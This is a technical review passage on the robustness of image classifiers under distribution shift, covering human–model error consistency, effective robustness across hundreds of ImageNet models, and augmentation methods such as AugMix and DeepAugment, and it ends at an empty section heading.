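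Only four to ten people took part in each of the 17 experiments. This is normal in vision research, where a few people each complete hundreds of trials under tightly controlled conditions. The time limit matters more than the number of participants for interpreting the results, because Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that people might have done better with longer to look.

### Error consistency

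Two observers can have the same accuracy and fail on completely different images. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy: quantifying trial-by-trial behaviour of CNNs and humans*, proposed a measure called error consistency to detect this. It is Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for agreement between two raters, applied to whether each answer was right or wrong:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp), where c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

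Here c_obs is the share of images on which both observers are right or both are wrong, p₁ and p₂ are their accuracies, and c_exp is the share expected if their mistakes were independent. A κ of 0 means the observers agree only as often as they would by chance, and a κ of 1 means they fail on exactly the same images.

Suppose a person gets 80 of 100 pictures right and a model gets 70 right. By chance, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of them. If both fail on the same 15 pictures, both are right on 65, so they agree on 80 and

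κ = (0.80 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) = 0.47

If the person and the model shared only six failures, they would agree on 62 pictures and κ would be 0. Even if the model failed on every picture that the person got wrong, κ would reach only 0.74, because the model makes more mistakes than the person. Scores for models with very different accuracies are therefore not perfectly comparable. κ also does not account for which wrong answer each observer gave.

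Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann found an average κ of 0.33 between two people on the cue-conflict images, but 0.07 between a person and ResNet-50. The table shows averages over all 17 datasets from the 2021 study.

| Model | Training images | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | about 1 million | 43.4% | 0.17 |
| ResNet-50 | about 1 million | 55.9% | 0.21 |
| BiT-M (a ResNet-101) | 14 million | 67.2% | 0.25 |
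| CLIP | 400 million | 70.8% | 0.28 |
| Large vision transformer | 14 million | 73.3% | 0.21 |
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 82.9% | 0.17 |

Noisy Student was the most accurate model, but its mistakes were no more like people's than AlexNet's were. More accurate models made more human-like mistakes on the five datasets where people still outperformed models, but not on the other 12.

Models agreed with each other far more than with people. On sketches, Geirhos and colleagues measured a κ of 0.74 between ResNet-50 and VGG-16, which have different architectures but the same training data. The κ between ResNet-50 and a copy trained on repainted images was 0.44. Networks trained on the same images may learn the same shortcuts, which could explain the difference. If so, a model can match human accuracy on a set of distortions without recognizing objects the way people do, and its score on that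 set is a poor guide to its accuracy on other kinds of images.

### Unusual poses and viewing time

People recognize images better when they have longer to look at them. Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023), in *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, therefore measured an image's difficulty by the minimum viewing time people needed to recognize it. They flashed images from ImageNet and ObjectNet for different lengths of time. People recognized most of the images in both datasets quickly. Models did much worse on the images that people needed longer to recognize.

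Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, combined a time limit with a shift similar to ObjectNet's. They rendered 3D models of 51 objects, such as a violin or a stretcher, without a background. Each object appeared upright and in up to two unusual poses, one that a Noisy Student network recognized and one that it didn't. Viewers chose between the correct name and a wrong one, usually the network's highest-scoring wrong answer.

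Half of the 24 participants saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and the other half for 150 milliseconds, followed by flickering noise. They then saw the same pictures again with no time limit and took about two seconds per picture on average. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| | Upright | Unusual poses |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
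| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

With enough time, people recognized objects in unusual poses without difficulty. When they saw an image for only 40 milliseconds, they did about as badly as the vision networks but made different mistakes. The networks mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, apparently because of its thin legs, while people under the time limit had trouble telling a jellyfish from a lampshade.

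The 67.1% accuracy makes the networks look worse than they are, because almost half of the unusual poses were ones that a network had already got wrong. The five networks averaged 54.2% on those and 80.0% on the rest. Noisy Student fails on roughly 15% of random poses, and weighting the two scores accordingly gives about 76%. People were nearly perfect on both groups, so they outscored the networks even on the poses that weren't chosen for a network's failure.

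The two-choice format probably helps people. Someone who can't identify a shape may work it out after reading "stretcher" and "matchstick", whereas the vision networks process the image before the two names are introduced. The multimodal models, which take text as well as images, get both names along with the picture. This might be why GPT-4o and Gemini did better than the vision networks, but Claude also had this advantage and did not do better. Ollikka and colleagues also point out that the 3D objects were available online, so Gemini may have trained on pictures of them. Rewording the question lowered Gemini's score on the harder poses from 95% to 91%.

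Tests with rendered objects can include poses that people seldom photograph, such as a fire engine seen from below. In *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, Abbas and Deny (2022) tested 38 networks on both rendered and real objects. Unusual poses lowered accuracy on the rendered objects by an average of 29.5 points. On frames from videos that people had filmed while walking around everyday objects, accuracy was only 5.2 points lower than on ImageNetV2 pictures of the same ten classes. Four networks trained on very large datasets did nearly as well on the frames as on the pictures. The videos probably include fewer extreme angles, so the large drop on rendered objects is a poor guide to how often pose causes mistakes in ordinary photographs.

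## Comparisons across hundreds of trained models

Models do worse on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet, while people do about equally well on both. Many published models use methods intended to help with shifted images. Taori and colleagues ran 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions to find out which of these methods work on unedited images. The tests took about a billion predictions.

"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" evaluated 204 models, including 78 with standard training, 86 with a robustness intervention, and 30 trained on substantially more data than ImageNet. These categories total 194, leaving ten models unaccounted for. The natural shifts were ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A, and two video collections, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust. Each model received two scores on each video collection, one on the anchor frames and one on the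 nearby frames where it did worst. The synthetic shifts were 38 corruptions, four adversarial attacks, and a version of ImageNet altered by style transfer.

### Effective and relative robustness

Suppose one model scores 80% on the standard test set and 75% under a shift, while another scores 90% and 76%. The second model is one point better on the shifted images, but its accuracy fell by 14 points and the first model's fell by only five. That lead may come entirely from the second model being a better classifier in general. If the two models used different robustness methods, ranking the methods by accuracy under shift would favour the wrong one.

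Taori and colleagues therefore compare each model with what an ordinary model of the same standard accuracy would score. If acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test set and acc₂ is accuracy under shift, the effective robustness of a model f is

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

The function β gives the expected score. It is a straight line on transformed axes:

logit(β(a)) = w · logit(a) + b, where logit(a) = ln(a / (1 − a))

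The logit scale is very similar to the probit scale that Recht and colleagues used. It stretches the ends of the range, so going from 90% to 95% is a larger change than going from 50% to 60%. The parameters w and b come from a fit to the standard models only, and a typical standard model has a ρ of about zero.

A model can have positive effective robustness and still be useless, because an intervention might lower both of its accuracies while leaving it above the line. The second measure, relative robustness, compares a model f′ that has the intervention with the same model f without it:

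τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

A useful intervention needs a positive ρ and a positive τ.

Noisy Student, for example, scores 88.3% on ImageNet, which is 2.02 on the logit scale. A line through just AlexNet and PNASNet has w ≈ 0.91 and b ≈ −0.48, so the expected value on ImageNetV2 is 0.91 × 2.02 − 0.48 = 1.36, or 79.6%. The fit to all the standard models gives 79.7%. Noisy Student scored about 80.8%, which is 1.1 points above that fit, and this difference is its effective robustness.

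Relative robustness (τ) matters because a model can have positive effective robustness and still be less accurate under distribution shift than an ordinary model. For example, a ResNet-50 trained against adversarial examples scores 62.4% on ImageNet and has an effective robustness of 0.5 points on ImageNetV2. But its accuracy on ImageNetV2 works out to about 50%, compared with about 63% for an ordinary ResNet-50, so its relative robustness is roughly −13 points.

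### Results on new photographs

Standard accuracy predicted accuracy under shift very well. A linear fit between the two accounted for essentially all of the variation among standard models on ImageNetV2, 95% on ObjectNet and on the ImageNet-Vid-Robust anchor frames, and 83% on the YTBB-Robust anchor frames. Most interventions left models on or near the line. The table gives some results for versions of ResNet-50.

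| Training | ImageNet accuracy | Average accuracy on corruptions | ρ on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, first version | 76.1% | 41.6% | −0.77 |
| Standard, second version | 76.1% | 42.1% | −0.36 |
| AugMix | 77.5% | 50.8% | −0.53 |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 44.7% | −1.10 |
| ImageNet plus repainted ImageNet | 74.6% | 47.9% | +0.55 |
| Four corruptions from ImageNet-C | 72.7% | 51.8% | +0.05 |
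| Adversarial examples | 62.4% | 32.4% | +0.53 |
| Additional Instagram images | 81.2% | 54.0% | +1.35 |

Training a model on four of the corruptions raised its average accuracy on corruptions by about ten points but lowered its accuracy on ordinary photographs. Its ImageNetV2 accuracy was still what the trend across models would predict from its ImageNet accuracy.

A ρ of half a point could easily be ordinary variation between models. The two standard ResNet-50s in the table have the same ImageNet accuracy, but their ρ differs by 0.4 points. A third in the collection has a ρ of +0.31, and GoogLeNet, a standard network from 2014, has +1.01.

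More training data was the only change that helped on several natural shifts, and it did not always help. On ImageNetV2, a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had a ρ of 2.1 points, and several networks trained on a billion Instagram images had about 1.5. But a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images had −0.2, and five models from the BiT family, which also learned from the larger version of ImageNet, ranged from −0.3 to −1.4. The ResNet-152 and the BiT models had broadly similar extra data but ρ values of opposite sign, so the number of images can't be the whole explanation.

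Taori and colleagues also trained models on less data, using as little as one thirty-second of ImageNet's images or only 125 of its classes. Accuracy fell, but the models stayed on the line. Adding more images of the same kind apparently moves a model along the line but not above it. The researchers note that this may not hold for datasets much larger than ImageNet.

Interventions helped more on ImageNet-R. Some models trained without extra data scored well above the trend line there, including some that used DeepAugment, which distorts training images by passing them through a deliberately damaged network.

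### Results on video frames

Adversarial training produced effective robustness on video. When Taori and colleagues used anchor-frame accuracy to predict accuracy on the worst nearby frame, the accuracy of adversarially trained models exceeded the prediction by an average of 6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 on YTBB-Robust. This makes some sense, because neighbouring frames differ by small changes, and these models are trained to withstand small changes.

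The models' effective robustness came with lower accuracy. Among the versions of ResNet-50, average relative robustness was −8.5 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and −0.7 on YTBB-Robust, so the ordinary network would usually have classified more of the worst frames correctly. Noisy Student was the main exception, combining high accuracy with effective robustness of 2.4 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 7.4 on YTBB-Robust.

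A few simpler interventions worked on the YTBB-Robust anchor frames. Training on JPEG-compressed images gave a ρ of 5.4 points and a τ of 6.3, and training on greyscale images gave a ρ of 6.9 and a τ of 1.8. Neither helped consistently on the other natural shifts. YTBB-Robust's categories also match ImageNet's classes poorly, so the line fitted to its results is a less reliable baseline.

### Does synthetic robustness predict natural robustness?

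If synthetic and natural robustness were correlated, models far above the line on corrupted images would also tend to be above it on new photographs. Taori and colleagues calculated the correlation across the models without standard training. A correlation of 1 would mean that synthetic robustness predicts natural robustness perfectly, and 0 would mean that the two have no linear relation.

| Natural shift | Correlation with robustness to corruptions | Correlation with robustness to adversarial attacks |
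|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| ObjectNet | −0.01 | −0.26 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, anchor frames | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| YTBB-Robust, anchor frames | 0.52 | 0.36 |

Corruption robustness accounts for about 6% of the variation in effective robustness on ImageNetV2, where the correlation is 0.24 (0.24² ≈ 0.06), and for none of the variation on ObjectNet.

The ImageNetV2 correlation probably understates the relation somewhat. Nearly all the models are within two points of the line, and versions of the same network can differ by half a point or more for no obvious reason. Nothing can predict that much noise well, so the correlation is low partly because there was little natural robustness to predict. That lack of robustness still counts against the interventions, which were meant to produce it.

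The video results qualify this finding. Their correlations of 0.5 to 0.6 are moderately strong, and Taori and colleagues do not explain them. Video frames are often blurred and compressed, so robustness to digital blur and compression may help more on video than on Flickr photographs.

An average over many corruptions can also hide individual ones that predict better. Robustness to changed brightness had a correlation of 0.56 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 and 0.48 on ObjectNet, compared with 0.08 and 0.00 for Gaussian noise. But the brightness figures come from ImageNet-C's saved files, and when the researchers changed the brightness in memory, without JPEG compression, the correlations fell to 0.34 and 0.11. Anyone who checks dozens of corruptions will also find a few high correlations by chance.

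Even a high correlation would not show that training on a corruption helps. A ResNet-50 trained on brightness changes had a ρ of −0.28 on ImageNetV2, about the same as the standard ResNet-50. Another model, trained on changes in colour saturation, lost 1% of its accuracy when the saturation changed, compared with 12% for the baseline, but on video it lost 18%, compared with 19% for the baseline.

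An earlier study of video frames reported correlations near 0.95 between video robustness and accuracy under colour changes. Taori and colleagues found equivalent correlations of roughly 0.1 to 0.5 in their testbed. They suggest two possible reasons for the difference: the earlier study prepared its video frames differently, and it did not control for standard accuracy. Classifiers with higher standard accuracy do better on both tests, so the two scores rise together even if neither kind of robustness contributes to the other.

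### Limits of comparing published models

The comparison is observational, since nobody assigned training methods to networks at random. The people who built each model chose its architecture, data and training settings together. Noisy Student was trained on more data than most of the other models, but it is also much larger and learned partly from labels that another network produced, so its position above the line can't be credited to any one of these differences.

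The 204 models also provide far fewer than 204 independent pieces of evidence. Of the 86 models with an intervention, 27 use the same one, a smoothing filter inside the network, applied in three sizes to nine architectures. Most of the others learned from the same 1.28 million ImageNet pictures. A conclusion like "most interventions don't help" therefore depends on which interventions people had published by 2020, and the evidence for it is strong for those methods but weaker for methods in general.

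The comparison is much better for disproving general claims than for finding causes. Several models in the testbed are very robust to corruption but have no robustness to new photographs, so robustness to corruption doesn't reliably carry over to new photographs.

### Data, model size and image resolution

In *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Djolonga, Yung and colleagues (2020) asked a similar question with fewer models and more controlled training. They first scored 39 models on 23 robustness measures and tested whether those scores helped identify which of 12 groups a model belonged to, such as EfficientNets or BiT models. Most measures added little information beyond ImageNet accuracy. The most informative ones used new datasets or video instead of altered ImageNet images.

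They then varied one thing at a time. Training a large ResNet on 13 million images instead of 1 million, and for ten times as long, cut its error on most shifted test sets by 20–30% in relative terms, so an error rate of 50% would fall to between 35% and 40%. Replacing a ResNet-50 with the larger network cut errors by 5–20%.

This result looks more encouraging than those for the BiT models, which use a very similar recipe and fall slightly below the ImageNetV2 line. The two findings are compatible, because a model that moves up the line makes fewer errors under shift without gaining any effective robustness. But Djolonga and colleagues also report that scale improved ImageNet accuracy only marginally and accuracy under shift disproportionately more, so the models probably did gain some effective robustness on some of their test sets.

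Some apparent robustness problems came from how testers prepared the images. Networks usually train on random crops, so objects look larger in training than in testing. Djolonga and colleagues tried eight test resolutions, and choosing the best one considerably raised most models' accuracy on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. It made little difference on ImageNet-C, whose images are only 224 pixels wide and contain no further detail. Nobody could choose the best resolution without labelled images from the new source.

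The SI-SCORE dataset was built to test what the larger models had learned. It contains images of 614 cut-out objects pasted onto 867 backgrounds at varying sizes, positions and rotations. With more training data, accuracy varied less across all three factors, and small objects benefited most. Although the images are synthetic, this result suggests a plausible reason for the gains on unedited pictures.

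### Where the line holds and where it fails

Effective robustness is measured from a line. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for one in *Accuracy on the Line*, using more than 3,000 trained models. On a probit scale, a straight line explained over 99% of the variation on ImageNetV2 and on CIFAR-10.2, another re-collected test set, and 98% on FMoW's satellite images. Changing the architecture, the training time or the amount of training data moved models along the line. On iWildCam, networks pre-trained on ImageNet followed a different line from networks trained from scratch. On Camelyon17 there was no line, and models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% at the new one. Some synthetic shifts also broke the pattern. On CIFAR-10, the line explained 99% of the variation for fog but only 44% for Gaussian noise. The figure for noise rose to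 93% when the noise had the same covariance as the pictures, meaning that its pixels varied together in the same way.

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to reverse the relation, making ID and OOD accuracy negatively correlated. Anyone using the line on a new dataset therefore has to check that it exists, which normally requires labels. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) offers a check that needs no labels, based on how often pairs of networks make the same prediction.

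### The choice of in-distribution test set

ImageNet accuracy is a sensible baseline for models trained on ImageNet, but less so for models trained on captioned web images, because ImageNet is not their training distribution. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* that the choice of baseline can reverse the result of a comparison.

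They compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. An example with invented numbers shows the problem:

| Model trained on | ImageNet test set | YFCC test set | ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 72% | 50% | 60% |
| YFCC | 65% | 60% | 60% |

The YFCC model looks more robust when ImageNet accuracy is the baseline, because it reaches 60% on ImageNetV2 despite scoring lower on ImageNet. The ranking reverses when YFCC accuracy is the baseline. Shi and colleagues found the same reversal with real models, where the group whose training data did not match the baseline appeared more robust.

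Their solution uses both test sets. If x is a model's accuracy on one and y its accuracy on the other, the expected accuracy under shift is

logit(β(x, y)) = w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b

When the baseline was a plane instead of a line, average effective robustness across four natural shifts fell from 5.96 points to 0.00 for models trained on LAION, another collection of captioned web images. On ImageNet-R, the share of variation that the baseline explained rose from 22% to 98%.

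Adding a second predictor always improves a fit, and the LAION models were among those used to fit the plane. Models that Shi and colleagues left out of the fit are a better test, and the result mostly holds up on them. For held-out, publicly available CLIP-style networks trained on LAION, average effective robustness fell from 22.6 points to 1.3, although 7.5 points remained on ImageNet-R.

These networks are still far better at recognizing drawings than ImageNet models with the same ImageNet accuracy, but the new formula attributes the advantage to their training data. If the LAION test set contains drawings, controlling for accuracy on it removes part of the ability that ImageNet-R measures. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that test sets like ImageNet-R may no longer be out of distribution for such models. Their method also requires knowing the training data, which many companies keep private.

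Another comparison avoids the baseline by measuring the share of ImageNet accuracy that a model keeps under shift. Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models*, examined more than 200 models and found only three that were accurate on ImageNet and kept at least 90% of that accuracy on natural shifts. All three had been trained on at least 400 million examples to match images with captions. No model they tested kept 90% of its ImageNet accuracy on artificial shifts.

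| Model | Accuracy kept on natural shifts | Accuracy kept on artificial shifts |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP (large version) | 94% | 68% |
| Noisy Student | 81% | 82% |

CLIP is clearly ahead on natural shifts and clearly behind on artificial ones, so a ranking on one kind of shift would have been a poor guide to the other. The two other models that passed the test on natural shifts, ALIGN and BASIC, had no published scores on artificial shifts, so one of them might have done well on both.

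### From ImageNet to practical datasets

Most of these studies treat raising ImageNet accuracy as the reliable way to raise accuracy elsewhere. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, tested this on six datasets collected for practical purposes. They further trained 19 architectures, with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83%, on each dataset and tuned the settings carefully. The table covers the architectures with ImageNet accuracy above 70%. A slope of 0.11 means that a gain of ten points on ImageNet corresponds to a gain of about one point on the new task.

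| Dataset | Slope | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Human Protein Atlas (microscope images) | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Caltech Camera Traps | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Melanoma (skin cancer) | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| Cassava leaf disease | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| APTOS (eye disease caused by diabetes) | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 0.00 | 0.05 |

On four of the six tasks, architectures after VGG brought little or no improvement. The eye-scan task still had room for improvement, since the winning competition entry scored 0.936 on the task's agreement scale. With extra data, larger images and stronger augmentation, ResNet-50 reached 0.896 and the deeper ResNet-152 reached 0.890. Changing the colours and geometry of the training images raised the score by about 0.03 by itself, more than any difference between the two networks.

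In this test, unlike those on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, the models are trained on the new task before they are scored. The camera-trap test also used the same camera locations as the training data. The result therefore doesn't contradict the line, but it does suggest that the line is a poor guide once the task itself changes. Fang and colleagues note that earlier studies found steady gains mainly on datasets that, like ImageNet, came from the web.

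### Twelve networks with the same design and data

Because published models differ in so many ways at once, a smaller comparison can sometimes be more informative. Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet*, tested 12 ResNet-50s that had all learned from ImageNet's pictures without labels, each by a different self-supervised method. For example, a method might train the network to give similar outputs for two crops of the same picture. The team then trained a final layer on ImageNet's labels for each one. These are five of the 12:

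| Method | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 75.1% | 61.4% | 18.9% | 19.2% |
| SwAV | 75.0% | 61.3% | 18.7% | 19.3% |
| MoCo | 74.4% | 61.1% | 24.4% | 26.1% |
| Barlow Twins | 73.2% | 59.6% | 20.2% | 21.6% |
| SimCLR | 67.5% | 52.8% | 15.1% | 15.2% |

The models rank in nearly the same order on ImageNetV2 as on ImageNet. On ImageNet-R, DINO and SwAV drop from first and second place to seventh and eighth, and MoCo rises from third to first. Second and eighth place are only about two points apart, so the drop in rank reflects a small difference in accuracy. MoCo's lead is more convincing, since it beats DINO by 5.5 points on ImageNet-R and 6.9 on sketches despite being slightly less accurate on ImageNet.

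The ImageNet-A ranks are even less informative. One method rose from seventh to first there with an accuracy of 3.3%, on images chosen because ResNet-50s misclassify them.

Because the architecture and the images were the same, MoCo's advantage on drawings must come from how its network was trained, though the methods also differ in details such as training time and data augmentation. A ranking on ImageNet or ImageNetV2 alone would not have shown this advantage.

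## Training experiments: does training against synthetic corruption help on real images?

Taori and colleagues mostly compared published models. A cleaner test is to train the same network with and without edited images, a technique called data augmentation, and compare the two versions on real shifts. Most networks already train on randomly cropped and mirrored images, but the methods below add much stranger edits.

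### AugMix

A long chain of random edits soon makes a picture unrecognizable. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, wanted training images that vary a lot but stay close to the original. Their program makes each new image in four steps:

1. Choose one to three simple operations at random, such as rotating the picture or shifting it sideways, and apply them one after another.
2. Do this three times, starting from the original each time.
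3. Blend the three results, using random weights that add up to 1.
4. Blend the outcome with the original, again with a random weight.

Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 100 and the three chains turn it into 120, 60 and 200. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the blend is 118. If the original then gets 40% of the final weight, the pixel ends up at about 111.

The program makes two such images from each photograph, and the loss includes a penalty if the network's answers for the three versions differ:

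loss = ℓ(p_orig, y) + λ · JS(p_orig; p₁; p₂)

JS = ⅓ · (KL[p_orig‖M] + KL[p₁‖M] + KL[p₂‖M])

Each p is the network's list of class probabilities for one version, M is the average of the three lists, and KL measures how far one distribution is from another. The penalty is zero if all three lists are identical. With only two classes and "dog" probabilities of 90%, 60% and 60%, the penalty is about 0.05.

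Hendrycks and colleagues left out noise, blur and changes to contrast, colour, brightness and sharpness, because ImageNet-C's rules forbid training on its corruptions. ResNet-50's mCE still fell from 80.6 (somewhat worse than the usual 76.7) to 68.4, and its error on clean images fell from 23.9% to 22.4%. On CIFAR-10-C, random chains alone lowered a network's error from 26.9% to 17.0%. Blending them lowered it to 13.1%, and adding the penalty to 11.2%, so most of the gain came from the variety of edits.

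### DeepAugment

*The Many Faces of Robustness* introduced DeepAugment, which distorts images in ways that people would be unlikely to think of programming by hand. It uses two networks that each return nearly the same picture they are given. CAE compresses and restores images, and EDSR enlarges them.

1. Load one of these networks and damage it at random, for example by setting some of its weights to zero or reversing their signs.
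2. Run a training photograph through it, also distorting the signals between its layers.
3. Save the output under the photograph's original label.
4. Repeat this for the whole training set with both networks, then train the classifier on the originals and the two distorted copies together.

The image networks don't need to be trained. A version with random architectures and random weights had an ImageNet-R error of 57.6%, compared with 57.8% for the original method. The benefit seems to come from the variety of the distortions rather than from anything CAE and EDSR have learned about images.

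### Renditions and real blur

The same paper tested these methods on ImageNet-R and on a new set, Real Blurry Images, which contains 1,000 photographs collected by searching Flickr for ImageNet class names plus the word "blurry". All rows below are for ResNet-50, and lower is better in every column.

| Training | mCE | Error on ImageNet-R | Error on Real Blurry Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.7 | 63.9% | 58.7% |
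| Adversarial examples | 94.0 | 68.6% | 71.6% |
| Speckle noise | 68.3 | 62.1% | 56.9% |
| About ten times as many labelled images | 65.8 | 62.8% | 54.8% |
| Repainted images | 69.3 | 58.5% | 56.7% |
| AugMix | 65.3 | 58.9% | 54.4% |
| DeepAugment | 60.4 | 57.8% | 54.2% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 53.6 | 53.2% | 51.7% |

Training with both DeepAugment and AugMix lowered the error on ImageNet-R by 10.7 points. The error on ordinary photographs of the same classes stayed at about 8%, so the improvement came from transfer from edited images to unedited ones, not from a better classifier overall. However, mCE predicts the size of this transfer poorly. AugMix and the larger training set have nearly the same mCE, but AugMix lowered the error on ImageNet-R by 5.0 points and the extra data lowered it by 1.1.

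Every method in the table that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on real blur, but the gains were much smaller. The combination lowered the average error on ImageNet-C's four blurs by 20 points, from 65% to 45%, and the error on the real photographs by seven points. With 1,000 photographs, a difference of a point or two between methods could be due to chance, but a difference of seven is very unlikely to be.

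### Storefronts in France and clothes at odd angles

Results on two other datasets from the same paper were much less encouraging. One, StreetView StoreFronts, contains Google Street View pictures of shops in 20 classes, such as bakery and pharmacy. The training pictures were taken in the US, Canada and Mexico in 2019 with a newer camera system. Each test set changes only the camera, the year or the country, so the cause of a drop in accuracy is much easier to identify than on ImageNetV2.

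| Training | Error, same source | Error, older camera | Error, France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 27.2% | 28.6% | 56.7% |
| Speckle noise | 28.5% | 29.5% | 57.4% |
| Repainted images | 29.9% | 31.3% | 59.3% |
| DeepAugment | 30.5% | 31.2% | 59.1% |
| AugMix | 26.6% | 28.0% | 55.4% |

Changing the camera or the year barely affected the error, but testing on images from France roughly doubled it, whatever the augmentation. French shops have different architecture and shopfront designs, and distorting American images doesn't reproduce those differences. The team could keep each copy of the data for only 30 days, so they tested augmentations here but not larger networks or extra data.

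DeepFashion Remixed contains photographs of clothes, with eight test sets that vary the size of the garment, the viewpoint, the zoom or how much of the garment is hidden. The score is mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and allows for several garments per picture. Standard training scored 77.6 on pictures like the training data and averaged 55.1 on the eight shifts. AugMix raised these scores to 80.4 and 57.3, which slightly widened the gap, and none of the other methods came close to closing it.

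The team also tried Random Erasure, which imitates hidden garments by deleting rectangles from training pictures. It raised the score on heavily hidden clothes from 41.2 to 42.6, but training on repainted images raised it to 43.2 without hiding anything, so imitating a shift evidently doesn't always help the most.

### The dispute between Hendrycks and Taori

In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks's team presented the results on renditions and blur as evidence against an early version of the study by Taori and colleagues. The team called these results "a resounding validation" of using synthetic benchmarks.

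Taori and colleagues responded by adding ImageNet-R and the DeepAugment models to their own comparison. They confirmed the main result on ImageNet-R, where DeepAugment with AugMix had an effective robustness of 10.2 points for ResNet-50 and 11.2 for ResNeXt-101, a larger network. But they found no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. The ResNet-50 trained with both methods classified 58% of corrupted images correctly, compared with 42% for an ordinary ResNet-50, yet its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was −0.08 points.

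Across models without standard training, the correlation between robustness to corruption and effective robustness on ImageNet-R was only 0.35. Among models with interventions other than adversarial training, it was 0.76, so for augmentation methods in particular, robustness on ImageNet-C predicts effective robustness on ImageNet-R fairly well.

Taori and colleagues agree with Hendrycks's team on nearly all the measurements. Both find that augmentation helps with renditions but does nothing for some natural shifts, and neither has a method that works everywhere. In the final version of their paper, Taori and colleagues claim that there is "often little to no transfer", which leaves room for exceptions like ImageNet-R. The two teams disagree mainly about which shifts should count. Taori and colleagues based their conclusion on new photographs and video frames, while Hendrycks's team gave more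 weight to renditions and blur. For someone who wants a classifier for holiday photographs, the shifts in new photographs and video frames matter more.

They also use different metrics. Hendrycks's team reports error rates and the gap between ordinary and shifted error. On ImageNet-R the choice hardly matters for the combination, which left ordinary accuracy almost unchanged. In other cases, either metric can mislead on its own. On DeepFashion Remixed, AugMix gained 2.2 points under shift but 2.8 on ordinary pictures, so the gap widened. Adversarial training narrowed the ImageNet-R gap from 56.0 points to 43.5, but only because error rose much more on ordinary photographs than on renditions.

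A separate experiment also found gains on renditions but not on new photographs. *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations* (2021) trained classifiers on distortions chosen to cause mistakes. The version that distorted images with EDSR gained 5.2 points on ImageNet-R and lost 2.1 on ImageNetV2. Its ImageNet accuracy fell by 1.8 points, so the loss on ImageNetV2 is almost exactly what the usual line relating the two accuracies predicts.

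### Spatial frequencies

One explanation for why an augmentation can help with one shift and not another is based on describing a picture as a sum of wave patterns. Broad waves, or low frequencies, carry gradual changes, such as a sky that darkens towards the top, while narrow waves, or high frequencies, carry fine detail such as fur and grain.

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) measured which frequencies each corruption changes. Natural images have most of their energy in the low frequencies. Gaussian noise spreads evenly over all frequencies, so it affects fine detail disproportionately, while fog and contrast changes are mostly low-frequency. Yin and colleagues suspected that training on noise teaches a network to ignore fine detail and depend more on broad patterns, which fog disrupts.

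To test this, they also put filters in front of the network. A low-pass filter removes the narrow waves from an image, and a high-pass filter removes the broad ones. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet images.

| | Standard | Trained on noise | Low-pass filter | High-pass filter | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.2% | 74.3% | 70.8% | 75.0% | 77.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 44.9% | 69.6% | 49.0% | 39.8% | 58.0% |
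| Frosted glass blur | 41.9% | 52.2% | 60.0% | 34.6% | 50.7% |
| Fog | 57.2% | 47.4% | 40.3% | 64.6% | 65.3% |
| Contrast | 44.5% | 35.8% | 34.7% | 49.1% | 56.6% |

The low-pass filter removes the high-frequency information that noise training supposedly teaches a model to ignore, and it produces the same pattern of gains and losses. The high-pass filter reverses the pattern, and together these results are good evidence for the explanation. AutoAugment, a varied mixture of image edits tuned for ordinary accuracy, avoided the trade-off and helped on all four corruptions, even after Yin and colleagues removed its contrast and brightness edits.

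But frequencies don't explain everything. When Yin and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on random noise with the same frequencies as fog, its accuracy on the heaviest fog fell from 74% to 46%. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore fine detail fairly easily, but not the broad patterns that carry most of a picture's content.

### Resemblance and ImageNet-C-bar

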